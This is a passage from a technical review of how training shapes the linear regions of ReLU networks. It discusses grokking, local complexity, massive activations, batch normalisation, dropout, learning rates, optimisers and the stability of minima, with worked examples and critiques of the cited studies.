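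The main evidence for a causal link is the order of events, but signs that accompany grokking can also appear without it. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to add numbers modulo 97. With a random split between training and validation data, the network grokked. When they always put a + b and b + a on the same side of the split, it did not grok in any of ten runs with different seeds and splits. Sudden spikes in the training loss, which earlier researchers had associated with grokking, still occurred. Tian and colleagues instead attribute grokking to poor overlap between the weights that fit the training data and those that fit the validation data. Tracking local complexity in their runs would be a good test of the migration account. If boundaries also migrated in the runs that never grokked, migration would not be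 enough to produce grokking.

### Why boundaries might leave the data late

Humayun and colleagues have no theory for the sequence they found. A classifier needs boundaries where its answer changes, but this doesn't explain why the boundaries take thousands of epochs to get there.

In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar suggest that weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, could explain a late fall in local complexity. They draw on a theory in which a network with a little weight decay first fits its data while its weights stay near their initial values, and only later drifts towards a solution with small weights. They prove that small weights limit local complexity, so local complexity could fall as the weights shrink. They describe the argument as a heuristic, because the theory assumes smooth networks and ReLU networks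 have kinks.

They also reproduced the late fall in local complexity on 1,000 MNIST images, with initial weights twice the usual size. As local complexity fell, the network's average slope near the data also fell, and the network became more robust. This partly fills the gap in the robustness argument, since robustness requires gentle slopes as well as distant boundaries. They prove a bound that connects local complexity and average slope, but it contains a factor that can change during training, and some of their experiments show a more complicated relationship.

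Patel and Montúfar define local complexity differently from Humayun and colleagues. They add random noise to every bias and calculate the average density of boundaries over the data. This measure can fall even if no boundary moves. Suppose one neuron has weight 1 and bias 0.5, the data are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the noise has standard deviation 0.05. The boundary is at 0.5, and the noise almost never moves it outside the data, so the local complexity is about 1. If weight decay divides both the weight and the bias by 100, the boundary without noise stays at 0.5. But the same noise now scatters it far more widely, and the local complexity falls to about 0.08. A fall in this measure may therefore reflect smaller weights instead of migration of the boundaries.

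Weight decay also can't explain every case. Humayun and colleagues used it only in their fully connected MNIST networks, but they saw migration in their other networks too. In the 2023 paper, stronger weight decay lowered the peak in local complexity but delayed or removed the final fall.

Patel and Montúfar also connect local complexity with the rank of a layer's features, roughly the number of independent directions in which its outputs vary. In one of their examples, both fell suddenly late in training. *Deep Grokking* (2024) reports a related pattern in deep fully connected networks. The networks' test accuracy improved in several separate stages, and the rank of their features fell again during the second stage.

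A more recent explanation concerns massive activations, a few hidden values that grow far larger than the rest. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue that these values push neurons away from their switching points. For example, a neuron's pre-activation minus its bias might vary between −1 and 1 in the area around an image. A hidden value of 50 that reaches the neuron through a weight of 0.1 adds 5, so the range becomes 4 to 6 and the neuron no longer switches anywhere in that area.

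Fahradyan and colleagues found that massive activations, falling local complexity and rising robustness appeared together in residual networks, vision transformers and small language models. In a small language model trained on Shakespeare, zeroing four of the largest activations raised local complexity from 11.7 to 43.1, while zeroing four random activations left it at 11.6. In a trained fully connected network with residual connections, zeroing the largest activation before the last layer raised the number of regions in a plane from 3,083 to 4,558.

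This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing, but removing the activations also damaged the networks. The Shakespeare model's accuracy fell from 63% to 26%. The experiment shows that these activations keep boundaries away in a trained network, but not that they drove them away during training. They also can't easily explain every case of migration, because large activations mostly persist from layer to layer through residual connections, and Humayun and colleagues saw migration in networks without such connections. Fahradyan and colleagues don't know why training produces these activations.

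Fahradyan and colleagues also found the late fall in larger models. In Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training, local complexity fell as massive activations and robustness grew. They tested robustness by attacking the numerical representations of the input tokens, not the text itself. These changes came relatively earlier in training than in the small networks. They tentatively attribute this to the much larger dataset.

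### When activation patterns settle

Researchers can also study boundaries by fixing a set of inputs and recording which neurons switch as the weights change. In *Regime Change Hypothesis*, Pérez-Corral and colleagues did this for 18 combinations of network and dataset, including fully connected networks on tabular data and MNIST, convolutional networks on images, and transformers on text and images. After every batch, they measured the average change in the weights and the fraction of neurons that had switched on a fixed set of validation examples.

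They report that changes in activation patterns die down about three times earlier than weight updates, but this figure compares the average heights of two curves rather than two times. For each run, they rescaled the curves for pattern changes and weight updates to range from roughly 0 to 1, averaged each over all of training, and divided the weight average by the pattern average. The mean ratio was 3.85, but it varied greatly between architectures, from about 1 on average for the four fully connected networks to 12 for GPT-2. Only the fully connected network trained on MNIST had a ratio below 1 (0.71), and its setting is the closest to most of the other experiments on regions.

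A high ratio can also arise because weight updates never shrink. For GPT-2, the weight average was 0.97, so the updates stayed close to their maximum size throughout. Pérez-Corral and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, and Adam and its variant AdamW rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients, so updates don't necessarily shrink as learning slows. The 12 runs with these optimisers had a mean ratio of 4.9, compared with 1.8 for the six with SGD. All the transformers used AdamW, so this comparison can't separate the optimiser's effect from the architecture's.

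A low rate of switching can still add up to a large change. If one neuron in 10,000 switches per batch and none switches back, 10,000 batches are enough to change the whole pattern. Activation patterns that look settled from one batch to the next could therefore still be changing slowly. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) reports that in a ReLU network trained on a two-class version of MNIST, the activation patterns for some examples kept switching late in training. This counts against a general rule that patterns settle early.

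### Whether the phases match

The four main studies observed different stretches of training:

| Study | Data and length of training | Measure | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanin and Rolnick | MNIST, 20 epochs | Distance to nearest boundary | Rises, then falls |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1,000 small MNIST images, 20 epochs | Upper bound on regions in a ball | Falls, then rises |
| Humayun and colleagues | 1,000 MNIST images, 20,000 epochs | Neurons that switch near a point | Falls, rises, falls |
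| Pérez-Corral and colleagues | 18 combinations, 4 to 159 epochs | Neurons that switch per batch | Falls, usually before weight updates do |

A longer distance to the nearest boundary and a lower local count both mean sparser boundaries, so the expansion and contraction that Hanin and Rolnick saw come in the same order as the first two phases of Humayun and colleagues. Hanin and Rolnick may have stopped too soon to see the final fall, since they trained for roughly 9,400 steps and it began at about 10,000 in the long MNIST run. The number of steps is only a rough guide, because Humayun and colleagues found that migration starts earlier with more training images.

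The early expansion could well be the same event in both sets of experiments, but the contraction is harder to match. In the 2023 MNIST experiments, local complexity rose sharply around training images but not around test images or random points, whereas Hanin and Rolnick found a similar contraction around all three. The rise also gradually disappeared as the number of correctly labelled training images increased, yet Hanin and Rolnick saw their contraction in ordinary MNIST training, which uses many such images.

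The idea that memorisation makes regions contract has reasonable support in the long runs on few images. When Humayun and colleagues gave MNIST images random labels, adding more of these images prolonged the rise in local complexity, with less effect around random points. But memorisation can't be the whole cause even in these runs. On correctly labelled MNIST, training accuracy had already peaked during the first fall in local complexity, so the later rise wasn't needed to get the labels right, although it may have helped to reduce the remaining error. On CIFAR-10, local complexity rose almost equally around training and test images.

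Memorisation is a much weaker explanation for the rebound that Hanin and Rolnick saw. If it caused the rebound in their region counts, networks that memorised many corrupted labels should have ended with many more regions, but they had only slightly more. Those counts cover whole lines, so they don't rule out a purely local effect, in which memorisation moves existing boundaries towards the training images without adding new ones. But that wouldn't explain why regions also contracted around random points.

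The evidence gives less support to the other half of the conjecture, that regions expand because the network is learning general patterns. Qi and Wei's networks also lost regions in the first ten epochs when trained on random points with random labels, which had no pattern to learn. When Humayun and colleagues enlarged the initial weights and biases, the first fall in local complexity disappeared. The early expansion therefore seems to depend more on how the network is initialized than on what it is learning.

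## How batch normalisation, dropout and learning rate shape regions

Two networks can reach the same accuracy on the same data and still have very different regions. Some of the difference comes from how they were trained, including whether training used batch normalisation or dropout. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each neuron's pre-activation to a standard mean and spread over the batch of examples in each training step. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the neurons at each step, so that the network can't rely on any one of them.

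Zhang and Wu carried out the most detailed study of how batch normalisation, dropout and learning rate affect individual regions. They call these "optimization techniques", but they trained every network with Adam, so the study doesn't compare optimisers. They tested two learning rates and examined the networks only after training.

### How Zhang and Wu measured regions

The plain network had three hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons and was trained on MNIST, with pixel values scaled to between −1 and 1. A second version added batch normalisation before each ReLU layer, and a third added dropout after each one. Each version was trained at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.0001, in batches of 256 images. Training was stopped early to limit overfitting, so networks with different learning rates may have trained for different numbers of steps. Test accuracies ranged from 97.5% to 98.3%, so any large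 differences between the regions had little effect on accuracy.

Zhang and Wu find the region around an image x* by writing one inequality per neuron. Let g(x) be a neuron's pre-activation minus its bias. The inequality requires g(x) to have the same sign as g(x*), which keeps the neuron in the same state. Inside the region g is linear, so its value and gradient at x* determine it everywhere in the region. For a second-layer neuron, g is linear only while the first layer's pattern stays fixed, which the first layer's inequalities guarantee. The procedure therefore works through the network layer by layer.

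At the input 0.3 in the four-neuron network from the first section, the first-layer neurons give the inequalities x − 0.2 ≥ 0, 0.5 − x ≥ 0 and 0.8 − x ≥ 0. Only the first neuron is on, so the second-layer neuron's weighted input is x − 0.2, and its bias of 0.15 gives the inequality 0.35 − x ≥ 0. The region runs from 0.2 to 0.35, so the inequalities for 0.5 and 0.8 are redundant.

If each inequality has the form wᵢ·x + cᵢ ≥ 0, the inradius is the largest r for which some centre x̄ satisfies

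wᵢ·x̄ + cᵢ ≥ r‖wᵢ‖ for every i

and also lies at least r inside the pixel limits. Dividing the left side by ‖wᵢ‖ gives the distance from x̄ to wall i, so the condition keeps every wall at least r away. All the conditions are linear in x̄ and r, which makes this a linear programme, a kind of problem that computers solve efficiently even with 4,640 inequalities. In the example, the best centre is 0.275 and the inradius is 0.075.

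### Narrower regions

Zhang and Wu compared the inradii of three kinds of region:

- regions that contain a test image
- regions on a boundary between classes, which they found by blending a test image with the average image of another class until the network's answer was about to change
- regions on the boundary between a test image and an adversarial example made from it

Batch normalisation produced the smallest inradii. Dropout mainly narrowed the regions on the boundaries between classes. These regions were usually narrower than those around test images, which fits Novak and colleagues' finding that region boundaries are sparser near real images. The regions on the way to adversarial examples looked more like those around test images. This makes sense because an adversarial example differs only slightly from its original, while the blends with an average image are unlike any real digit.

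The larger learning rate made the inradii more varied, though less so with batch normalisation.

Zhang and Wu also drew the regions of smaller networks, with 20 neurons per layer, in a plane through the input space. Batch normalisation and dropout each produced many more regions than plain training. With batch normalisation, the regions were fairly even in size. With dropout, many region boundaries ran in similar directions and clustered around where the network's answer changed. The same patterns appeared in networks with only two inputs, which learned to separate two spirals.

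None of these comparisons includes the networks before training, so the differences between the trained networks could have developed during training or been there from the start.

### The directions of the boundaries

The direction of a region's wall is the gradient, up to sign, of the neuron that creates it. For a region containing a test image, Zhang and Wu measured the angle between the walls of every pair of the 3,072 neurons. Walls from deeper layers pointed in more similar directions than walls from the first layer. Dropout and the larger learning rate strengthened this pattern, while batch normalisation brought the walls closer to right angles with each other.

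Two random directions in 784 dimensions are typically within about two degrees of perpendicular, so chance alone would produce walls at nearly right angles. Batch normalisation therefore seems to prevent an alignment that otherwise develops, without needing to arrange the walls in any special way. When Zhang and Wu started from orthogonal weights, training destroyed the orthogonality.

The angles include those from redundant inequalities, whose walls never touch the region, because removing these inequalities would have taken too long. The published figure shows only one region per network, but the paper reports the same patterns for almost all regions that contain test images.

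*Implicit regularization of dropout* (2022) offers a possible reason for the alignment. It reports that dropout makes the weights of ReLU networks "condense", meaning that many neurons' weight vectors come to point in the same few directions. The weights did not condense without dropout. A first-layer neuron's weights set the direction of its boundary, so neurons with aligned weights have parallel boundaries. The experiments used small networks with one or two hidden layers, but the effect matches what Zhang and Wu saw.

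### Several classes in one region

Hanin and Rolnick suggested that a network is unlikely to classify two points in the same linear region differently. If that were true, the distance from an image to the nearest region boundary would be a rough lower limit on the distance to an adversarial example, because changing the network's answer would usually require moving the image into another region.

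A linear region can contain more than one class. A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. If two scores are x and 1 − x, the prediction changes at x = 0.5, although both scores are linear and no neuron switches on or off there.

Zhang and Wu tested how often this happens. For 1,000 test images, they searched each image's region for the point where the network gave the highest probability to a 0, then to a 1, and so on through all ten classes. The logarithm of the probability is a concave function inside the region, so the search can't get stuck at a point that is only locally best. If the network chose a class at that class's best point, the region contained the class. They also recorded the distance from the image to the farthest of the ten points, which they call the distortion, as an informal measure of the region's size. They repeated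 the test on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Data and learning rate | Measure | Plain | Batch normalisation | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.001 | Classes per region | 1.116 | 1.083 | 1.012 |
| MNIST, 0.0001 | Classes per region | 8.766 | 2.622 | 1.048 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | Classes per region | 7.811 | 9.984 | 2.901 |
| MNIST, 0.001 | Distortion | 26.35 | 14.90 | 25.28 |
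| MNIST, 0.0001 | Distortion | 23.81 | 7.61 | 25.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | Distortion | 27.08 | 20.85 | 25.25 |

In the plain MNIST network trained at the smaller learning rate, an average region contained almost nine classes. Two points in the same region can therefore easily belong to different classes, contrary to Hanin and Rolnick's suggestion. At the larger learning rate, most regions contained only one class, so their suggestion was a fair description of some networks but not others.

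The distortions show how elongated these regions are. Points within the MNIST pixel limits are at most 56 units apart, so a region that extends 24 units from a test image reaches almost halfway across the space. The same region can be extremely narrow in other directions.

A weaker version of the heuristic could still hold for regions of this shape, with the distance to the nearest region boundary serving as a very loose lower limit on the distance to an adversarial example. If Hanin and Rolnick's range of 0.4/n to 1.5/n holds for a network with n = 3,072 neurons, the nearest boundary would be less than 0.001 units from a typical point. Another class can lie in the same region and still be thousands of times further away than that boundary. Testing this would require comparing the two distances for each image.

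The distortions also help explain the differences between the networks. At the smaller learning rate, batch normalisation cut the distortion by about two thirds, so its regions may contain fewer classes because they are smaller. Dropout had almost no effect on the distortion but left about one class per region, so its regions must tend to end where the answer changes. This fits with its boundaries crowding around those places. The larger learning rate didn't shrink the plain network's regions either, but it may have given the image's own class a larger lead in score throughout the region.

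### Neighbouring regions

To explore what surrounds a region, Zhang and Wu moved up to 0.2 units away from each of the 1,000 test images in 100 random directions. They chose only directions in which none of the ten class scores changes within the image's own region, so any change in the scores must come from crossing into another region.

Networks with batch normalisation or the smaller learning rate usually had more distinct regions around an image. The learning rate had a different effect in Hanin and Rolnick's memorisation task, where a rate of 0.001 gave the most regions, but they counted regions across a whole plane.

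Zhang and Wu then compared the slopes in these neighbouring regions, using the gradient of the difference between the two highest scores, which points in the direction that increases this difference fastest. The gradients of neighbouring regions were very similar, and batch normalisation made them slightly less so. The function's slope therefore barely changes across many of the region boundaries around an image. This similarity may not extend to much deeper networks, since it faded quickly with depth in earlier work that Zhang and Wu cite.

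### Convolutional networks

The CIFAR-10 networks had three convolutional layers followed by a layer of 1,024 neurons, and reached 68.2% to 70.1% accuracy. Zhang and Wu used only the learning rate of 0.001, because other rates changed the accuracy too much for a fair comparison.

As on MNIST, batch normalisation and dropout both narrowed the regions, and dropout had more effect near the boundaries between classes. Batch normalisation again brought the walls closer to right angles, and dropout moved them further from right angles. Most pairs of walls in a convolutional network are exactly at right angles anyway, because each neuron receives only a small patch of the image and most pairs of patches don't overlap.

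The effect on the number of classes per region differed most between the two datasets. On MNIST, batch normalisation reduced the number at both learning rates. On CIFAR-10, batch normalisation raised it from 7.811 to 9.984, so almost every region contained all ten classes even though the regions were smaller. The CIFAR-10 network was only about 70% accurate, so the correct class probably leads the others by less than on MNIST, and a small change to the input can be enough to change the prediction.

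Batch normalisation also increased the number of neighbouring regions by less than it had in the fully connected networks. Dropout reduced the similarity between neighbouring gradients too, which it hadn't clearly done on MNIST.

### Why batch normalisation brings boundaries closer

The arithmetic of batch normalisation explains much of its effect. Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's pre-activation z(x) over the batch. Batch normalisation replaces z(x) − b_z with

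γ · (z(x) − m)/s + β

where γ and β are learned numbers that start at 1 and 0. (In practice, a tiny constant added to the variance prevents division by zero.) The neuron switches where this expression is zero, so its effective bias is

m − (β/γ) · s

The original bias b_z has no influence, because adding a constant to every pre-activation also raises the mean by that constant. When β is 0, the neuron switches where its pre-activation equals the batch average. For a first-layer neuron, the boundary then passes through the average of the inputs.

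Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *Batch Normalization Explained*, prove that batch normalisation places each first-layer neuron's boundary as close as possible to the data, measured by average squared distance. For a neuron with weights w and effective bias c, this distance is the average of (z(x) − c)²/‖w‖², where z(x) = w·x. For given weights, it is smallest when c is the mean of z(x), which is the value batch normalisation uses. The proof uses no labels and holds for any weights, including random ones.

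They tested this on a residual network with random weights by counting the boundaries that passed through small balls around 100 CIFAR images. Batch normalisation concentrated boundaries around these images but not around random images with the same mean and variance. Neither random biases nor zero biases produced this concentration. The smaller regions that Zhang and Wu found with batch normalisation therefore probably existed, at least in part, before training.

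During training, the boundaries also shift from batch to batch because each batch has a different mean. The typical shift is the standard deviation s divided by the square root of the batch size, which is s/4 for 16 examples and s/16 for 256. Balestriero and Baraniuk compare this jitter to dropout and argue that it moves the decision boundary further from the training examples. When they added noise to increase the variation by about 15%, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 93.34% to 93.68%.

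The repeated recentring may also explain why batch normalisation prevented or greatly delayed grokking in Humayun and colleagues' experiments. Each training step moves the boundaries back near the average of the batch, which counteracts their migration away from the data.

### Exact counts with batch normalisation

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, extended the theory to learned values of β and γ and counted regions exactly. In a single layer with two inputs, the number of regions in a square is

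1 + lines that cut the square + pairs of lines that cross inside it

as long as the lines are in general position. Batch normalisation affects both terms. A small β/γ keeps a line close to the average of the data, and two such lines usually cross close to it as well, unless they are nearly parallel. Without batch normalisation, a layer has no such guarantee. Whatever its weights, some choice of biases puts every line outside the square and leaves one region.

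At the start of training, batch normalisation produces few regions for a different reason. All β are zero, so every line passes through the same point, and 32 lines make only 64 regions. Tiny shifts in the lines are enough to separate the crossings, which can raise the count to nearly 529, the total for 32 lines in general position.

Qi and colleagues trained networks on 200 points in the plane, with and without batch normalisation, and counted the regions in a square centred on the data. The last column of the table gives the number of regions that one hidden layer with the same number of neurons makes in the whole plane:

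| Data | Hidden layers | Regions without batch normalisation | Regions with it | One-layer total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five rings | 1 of 128 | 2,238 | 6,552 | 8,257 |
| Half-moons | 1 of 128 | 3,968 | 6,784 | 8,257 |
| Random points | 1 of 128 | 2,953 | 5,830 | 8,257 |
| Five rings | 3 of 128 | 29,351 | 161,100 | 73,921 |
| Half-moons | 3 of 64 | 5,868 | 30,434 | 18,529 |
| Random points | 5 of 32 | 2,617 | 38,255 | 12,881 |

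The total number of regions is fixed for a single hidden layer, so batch normalisation can only move regions into the square from elsewhere. At this width, at least 95% of the difference came from extra crossings between lines inside the square rather than from extra lines cutting it.

More surprisingly, the deeper networks with batch normalisation had 1.6 to 3 times as many regions in the square alone as a network with one hidden layer has in the whole plane. Random networks of any depth usually have about as many regions in the plane as a one-layer network, so batch normalisation must have created regions here as well as moving them.

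The zigzag example from the section on random networks suggests how batch normalisation can add regions. In that example, a random bias had a 1 in 100 chance of landing in the narrow band that the zigzag's 100 stretches covered. Batch normalisation sets the effective bias to the zigzag's average height, which always lies in the band. If the data are spread evenly, every stretch crosses that height and the neuron switches 100 times.

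Hanin and Rolnick's upper bound on the number of regions doesn't cover networks with batch normalisation. The bound requires that each bias can still vary when all the other parameters are known, but with batch normalisation the weights and the data almost determine the effective bias.

However, we can learn little about long training from these experiments. With 200 points in batches of 64, 100 epochs take only 400 steps. Adam changes each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate, here 0.0001, at each step, so β could move only about 0.04 from zero, and every line must still have been very close to the average of its batch. The spread across ten runs was also at most 22 regions, even for counts in the thousands, which is surprisingly small for networks with different random starting weights.

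Part of the early increase in the number of regions that Qi and colleagues found comes from how they counted. They used the running averages that batch normalisation stores during training for use afterwards, when the network no longer has a batch to average over. These start at a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so batch normalisation does almost nothing at first, and its effect changes as the averages move towards the data's actual mean and variance.

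For larger inputs, they measured how close the boundaries were to the average of the data in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. In each of three hidden layers, batch normalisation brought more boundaries within almost any given distance of the average. Real images can lie far from that average, however. Balestriero and Baraniuk's counts around actual images are more direct evidence that boundaries are dense near the data, but those counts come from untrained networks.

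### More regions with dropout

In *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) tested how dropout affects the number of linear regions. They needed networks that are easy to optimise over, for example to find the input with the lowest output, and fewer regions should make this easier. Their networks had two inputs and between one and ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons. They trained the networks with Adam for 300 epochs and counted every region in a square of the input space.

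In one experiment, 240 networks were trained with dropout to reproduce a smooth function with several peaks and valleys. Switching off 10% of the neurons at each step led to 4.1 times as many regions on average as training without dropout, and switching off 20% led to 3.5 times as many. This confirms, in a task without classes, Zhang and Wu's view that dropout increases the number of regions. The lower figure at 20% shows that more dropout doesn't always mean more regions.

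Redundancy may explain how dropout produces more regions while also aligning their boundaries, even though parallel lines never cross and so make few regions. If one neuron creates an important bend in the function, the bend disappears whenever dropout switches off that neuron. The function can keep a similar bend if several neurons create one in slightly different places. One boundary then becomes a bundle of nearly parallel ones, with narrow regions between them. In a classifier, these bundles would form mostly where the predicted class changes, which is where Zhang and Wu found narrow regions.

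Plate and colleagues also measured the share of neurons they could prove never switch inside the square, and found that dropout lowered it by about 20 percentage points. That could explain the extra regions, since a neuron that never switches adds no boundary. But their proof relies on rough limits on each pre-activation, and dropout made those limits about 13 to 15 times wider, so the method may have missed some neurons that never switch. This problem doesn't affect the region counts.

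Penalising large weights, by contrast, reduced the number of regions. Plate and colleagues added the sum of the absolute values of the weights and biases, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the training error. At a strength of 0.001, the networks had 28% as many regions as without the penalty, and at 0.0001 they had 46%. The two weakest penalties made little difference. The strongest penalties also made some networks less accurate, especially on a function with many small ripples, so part of the drop in regions came from networks that no longer fitted the function well.

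### Shorter curves with more regions

Raghu and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment, in which training had lengthened the trajectory, on a convolutional network with batch normalisation. At the start, the batch normalisation layers were unstable because some divided by a variance close to zero. After a few hundred training steps, these layers shortened the trajectory, which might suggest that batch normalisation makes a network's function simpler.

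Even with a single neuron, batch normalisation can shorten the output curve while increasing the number of regions. Suppose the neuron's pre-activation is 10x + 5 and the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The neuron is always on and its output rises from 5 to 15, so the output curve has length 10 and there is one region. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean, 10, and divides by the standard deviation, about 2.9. The neuron now switches on at x = 0.5, so its output stays at zero until then and rises to about 1.7. The curve is now less than a fifth as long, and there are two regions.

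In batch normalisation, subtracting the mean moves a neuron's boundary towards the data without changing the length of its pre-activation curve. Dividing by the standard deviation shortens a curve with a large spread without moving the boundary. Zhang and Wu's finding of smaller regions is therefore compatible with Raghu and colleagues' finding of shorter curves, although neither group measured both in the same network.

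Raghu and colleagues also tried to shorten curves without batch normalisation. They replaced each batch normalisation layer with one that rescales its signals by a learned factor and penalises the length of the curve running through the examples in a batch. The new network was about as accurate as the one with batch normalisation, after slightly longer training, and considerably more accurate than one with neither kind of layer. This method doesn't recentre the pre-activations, so a network can apparently be about as accurate without moving its boundaries towards the average of each batch.

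Balestriero and Baraniuk argue that the position of the boundaries between regions matters. They calculated batch normalisation's means and standard deviations once for an untrained ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers, and kept them fixed while it trained on ImageNet. It learned faster and reached higher accuracy than a network that started from random weights alone. But the fixed values rescale the signals as well as moving the boundaries, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Subtracting only the means in one network and dividing only by the standard deviations in another would separate them.

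## Whether the optimiser itself changes the regions

Zhang and Wu trained every network with Adam, as did Hanin and Rolnick, so neither study shows whether a different optimiser would have produced different regions.

SGD updates each weight and bias by subtracting its gradient for a batch, multiplied by the learning rate. Adam also divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradient. Suppose a first-layer neuron has two weights, with steady gradients of 1 and 0.01. SGD moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second, whereas Adam moves both by about the same amount. The weights set the direction of the neuron's boundary, so the two optimisers begin to turn it differently at the first step.

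A clean comparison would start every optimiser from the same weights and use the same batches. The learning rate needs to be tuned separately for each one, because a good rate for SGD is usually far too large for Adam.

### A sweep of 335,671 networks

Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, with randomly chosen settings. The networks had 1 to 65,536 neurons per layer, depths of 2 to 65, and initial weights from half to eight times the usual size. The optimisers were SGD, SGD with momentum (which carries over part of earlier steps), Adam, RMSProp (which rescales steps much as Adam does), and L-BFGS (which uses its last few steps to estimate the curvature of the loss and set the next step).

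They then compared pairs of networks, one trained on small batches and the other on all 50,000 images at every step. The two networks in a pair otherwise shared their settings, and both had to classify every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. The small-batch networks generalised better, meaning their accuracy dropped less from training images to test images. They were also less sensitive, meaning their predicted probabilities changed less when the input changed slightly. The number of transitions did not follow the same pattern, although it did in the paper's other paired comparisons, such as training on true versus random labels.

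This is weak evidence about the update rule because only L-BFGS used the full batch, so the networks in each pair differed in batch size as well as optimiser. They also differed in the number of updates. The small-batch networks took up to 524,288 steps, while L-BFGS took at most 2,684, about the number of passes through the data in 524,288 batches of 256. The sweep includes SGD, momentum, Adam and RMSProp at the same batch sizes, but the paper doesn't compare their transition counts.

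Sensitivity can fall without any boundary moving, because it also depends on how confident the network is. Suppose a network with one input, x, chooses between two classes, and the first class's score exceeds the second's by 5x. At x = 1 the probability of the first class is 0.993, and it changes by 0.033 per unit of x. If training doubles the difference in scores to 10x, the probability rises to 0.99995 and changes by only 0.00045 per unit. Sensitivity has fallen by a factor of about 73, yet every neuron may still switch on or off at the same inputs as before.

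### Large steps and sharp minima

Theory offers several reasons why training might favour fewer boundaries or put them in different places. One depends on the size of the steps.

Suppose a network has a single parameter θ and its loss near a minimum is λθ²/2, where λ is the sharpness of the minimum. Gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ at each step. If η is 0.1 and λ is 15, the factor is −0.5, so θ jumps across the minimum and lands half as far away. If λ is 25, the factor is −1.5, and each jump lands further away. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where λ is below 2/η. With many parameters, the same limit applies to the curvature in the direction in which the loss curves most.

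Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, worked out what this limit means for the function. They studied networks with one input and one hidden layer that fit their training data exactly, with squared error as the loss. If SGD can settle on such a function, then

sum over breakpoints of |change in slope| · g(position) ≤ 1/η − 1/2

as long as no breakpoint lies exactly on a training point. (A second theorem covers that case with a looser limit.)

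A large change in slope makes the loss sharp. A neuron that contributes v·ReLU(wx − b) to the output changes the slope by v·w. If that product is 100, at least one of v and w must be 10 or more in size. A small change in the other then has a large effect on the output, and therefore on the error, at training points well past the neuron's switching point.

The weight g measures how strongly the training data constrain a breakpoint. It is the smaller of two values, one for each side of the breakpoint. Each value is P² · D · √(1 + M²), where P is the fraction of training inputs on that side, D is their average distance from the breakpoint and M is their average value. For inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, g is 0.14 at the centre and 0.0013 at 0.8. A single breakpoint at the centre can change the slope by at most 10.7 with a learning rate of 0.5, and by at most 3.6 with a learning rate of 1.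 At 0.8 both limits are about 100 times as high, and outside the data there is no limit.

The theorem limits how much the function bends, not how many regions it has. One breakpoint where the slope changes by 3 counts about as much toward the limit as 300 neighbouring breakpoints where it changes by 0.01 each.

Mulayoff and colleagues trained networks from the same starting point with different step sizes. Larger steps gave smoother functions, especially in the middle of the data, and the sharpness ended up at the limit of 2/η, where η is the step size. To test cause and effect, they also kept two runs identical until they were near a minimum, then tripled the step size in one. Its loss jumped, and it settled on a different, smoother function.

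*Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to noisy data that the network doesn't fit exactly, which adds a term to the limit that grows with the remaining error. It also shows that, for evenly spaced points whose labels are pure noise, gradient descent can fit n points exactly only if the learning rate shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². Neighbouring points are about 1/n apart, but their labels typically differ by an amount that doesn't depend on n, so the slope has to change by order n at nearly every point, for a total of order n².

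In one experiment, a network of 100 neurons was trained on 30 noisy points from a tent-shaped function. With a learning rate of 0.4, the learned function had few breakpoints among the data. Most ended up outside the data's range of −0.5 to 0.5, including one beyond −800. With a learning rate of 0.01, the function had more breakpoints among the data and began to fit the noise.

Large steps seem to have reduced the local count of regions by moving boundaries outside the range of the data, with little or no effect on the total count. Many of the neurons had become identical over that range, but Qiao and colleagues checked that they still differed elsewhere. A hundred neurons that switch at different points make 101 regions on the whole line, whatever the learning rate.

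*The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) extends the theory to networks with several inputs, where larger steps again lead to smoother functions. Zhang and Wu's results with Adam on deeper networks are consistent with this.

The effect of the learning rate depends on the update rule. If an optimiser multiplies a parameter's step by p, the factor in the one-parameter example becomes 1 − ηpλ, and the limit on sharpness becomes 2/(ηp). In Adam, p differs between parameters and changes during training, so a minimum too sharp for gradient descent could be stable for Adam, or the reverse. This is a good reason to expect different optimisers to leave different boundaries, but the theorems cover only gradient descent and SGD.

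### Pressure towards small weights

Weight decay discourages much the same bending as large steps do. If a neuron with weights v and w changes the slope by s, then v·w = s, and v² + w² is at least 2|s|. A penalty on squared weights is therefore also a penalty on changes in slope. Qiao and colleagues call this similarity to large steps a pleasant surprise. Unlike the effect of large steps, the penalty from weight decay is just as strong at the edges of the data as in the middle.

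Weight decay can also move boundaries. Suppose the data run from 0 to 1 and a neuron has weight 1 and bias -0.5, so its boundary is at 0.5. If weight decay shrinks the weight to 0.4 and leaves the bias alone, the boundary moves to 1.25, outside the range of the data.

The fullest theory of how the size of the weights affects regions is in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*. It uses the measure of local complexity described earlier, the average density of boundaries over the data when every bias has some random noise. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, Patel and Montúfar prove that

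local complexity ≈ sum over neurons z of E[ ||∇z(x)|| · ρ_z(z(x)) ]

where ρ_z is the density of the noisy bias. This is Hanin and Rolnick's formula for random networks, except that the weights are now the trained ones and only the noise is random.

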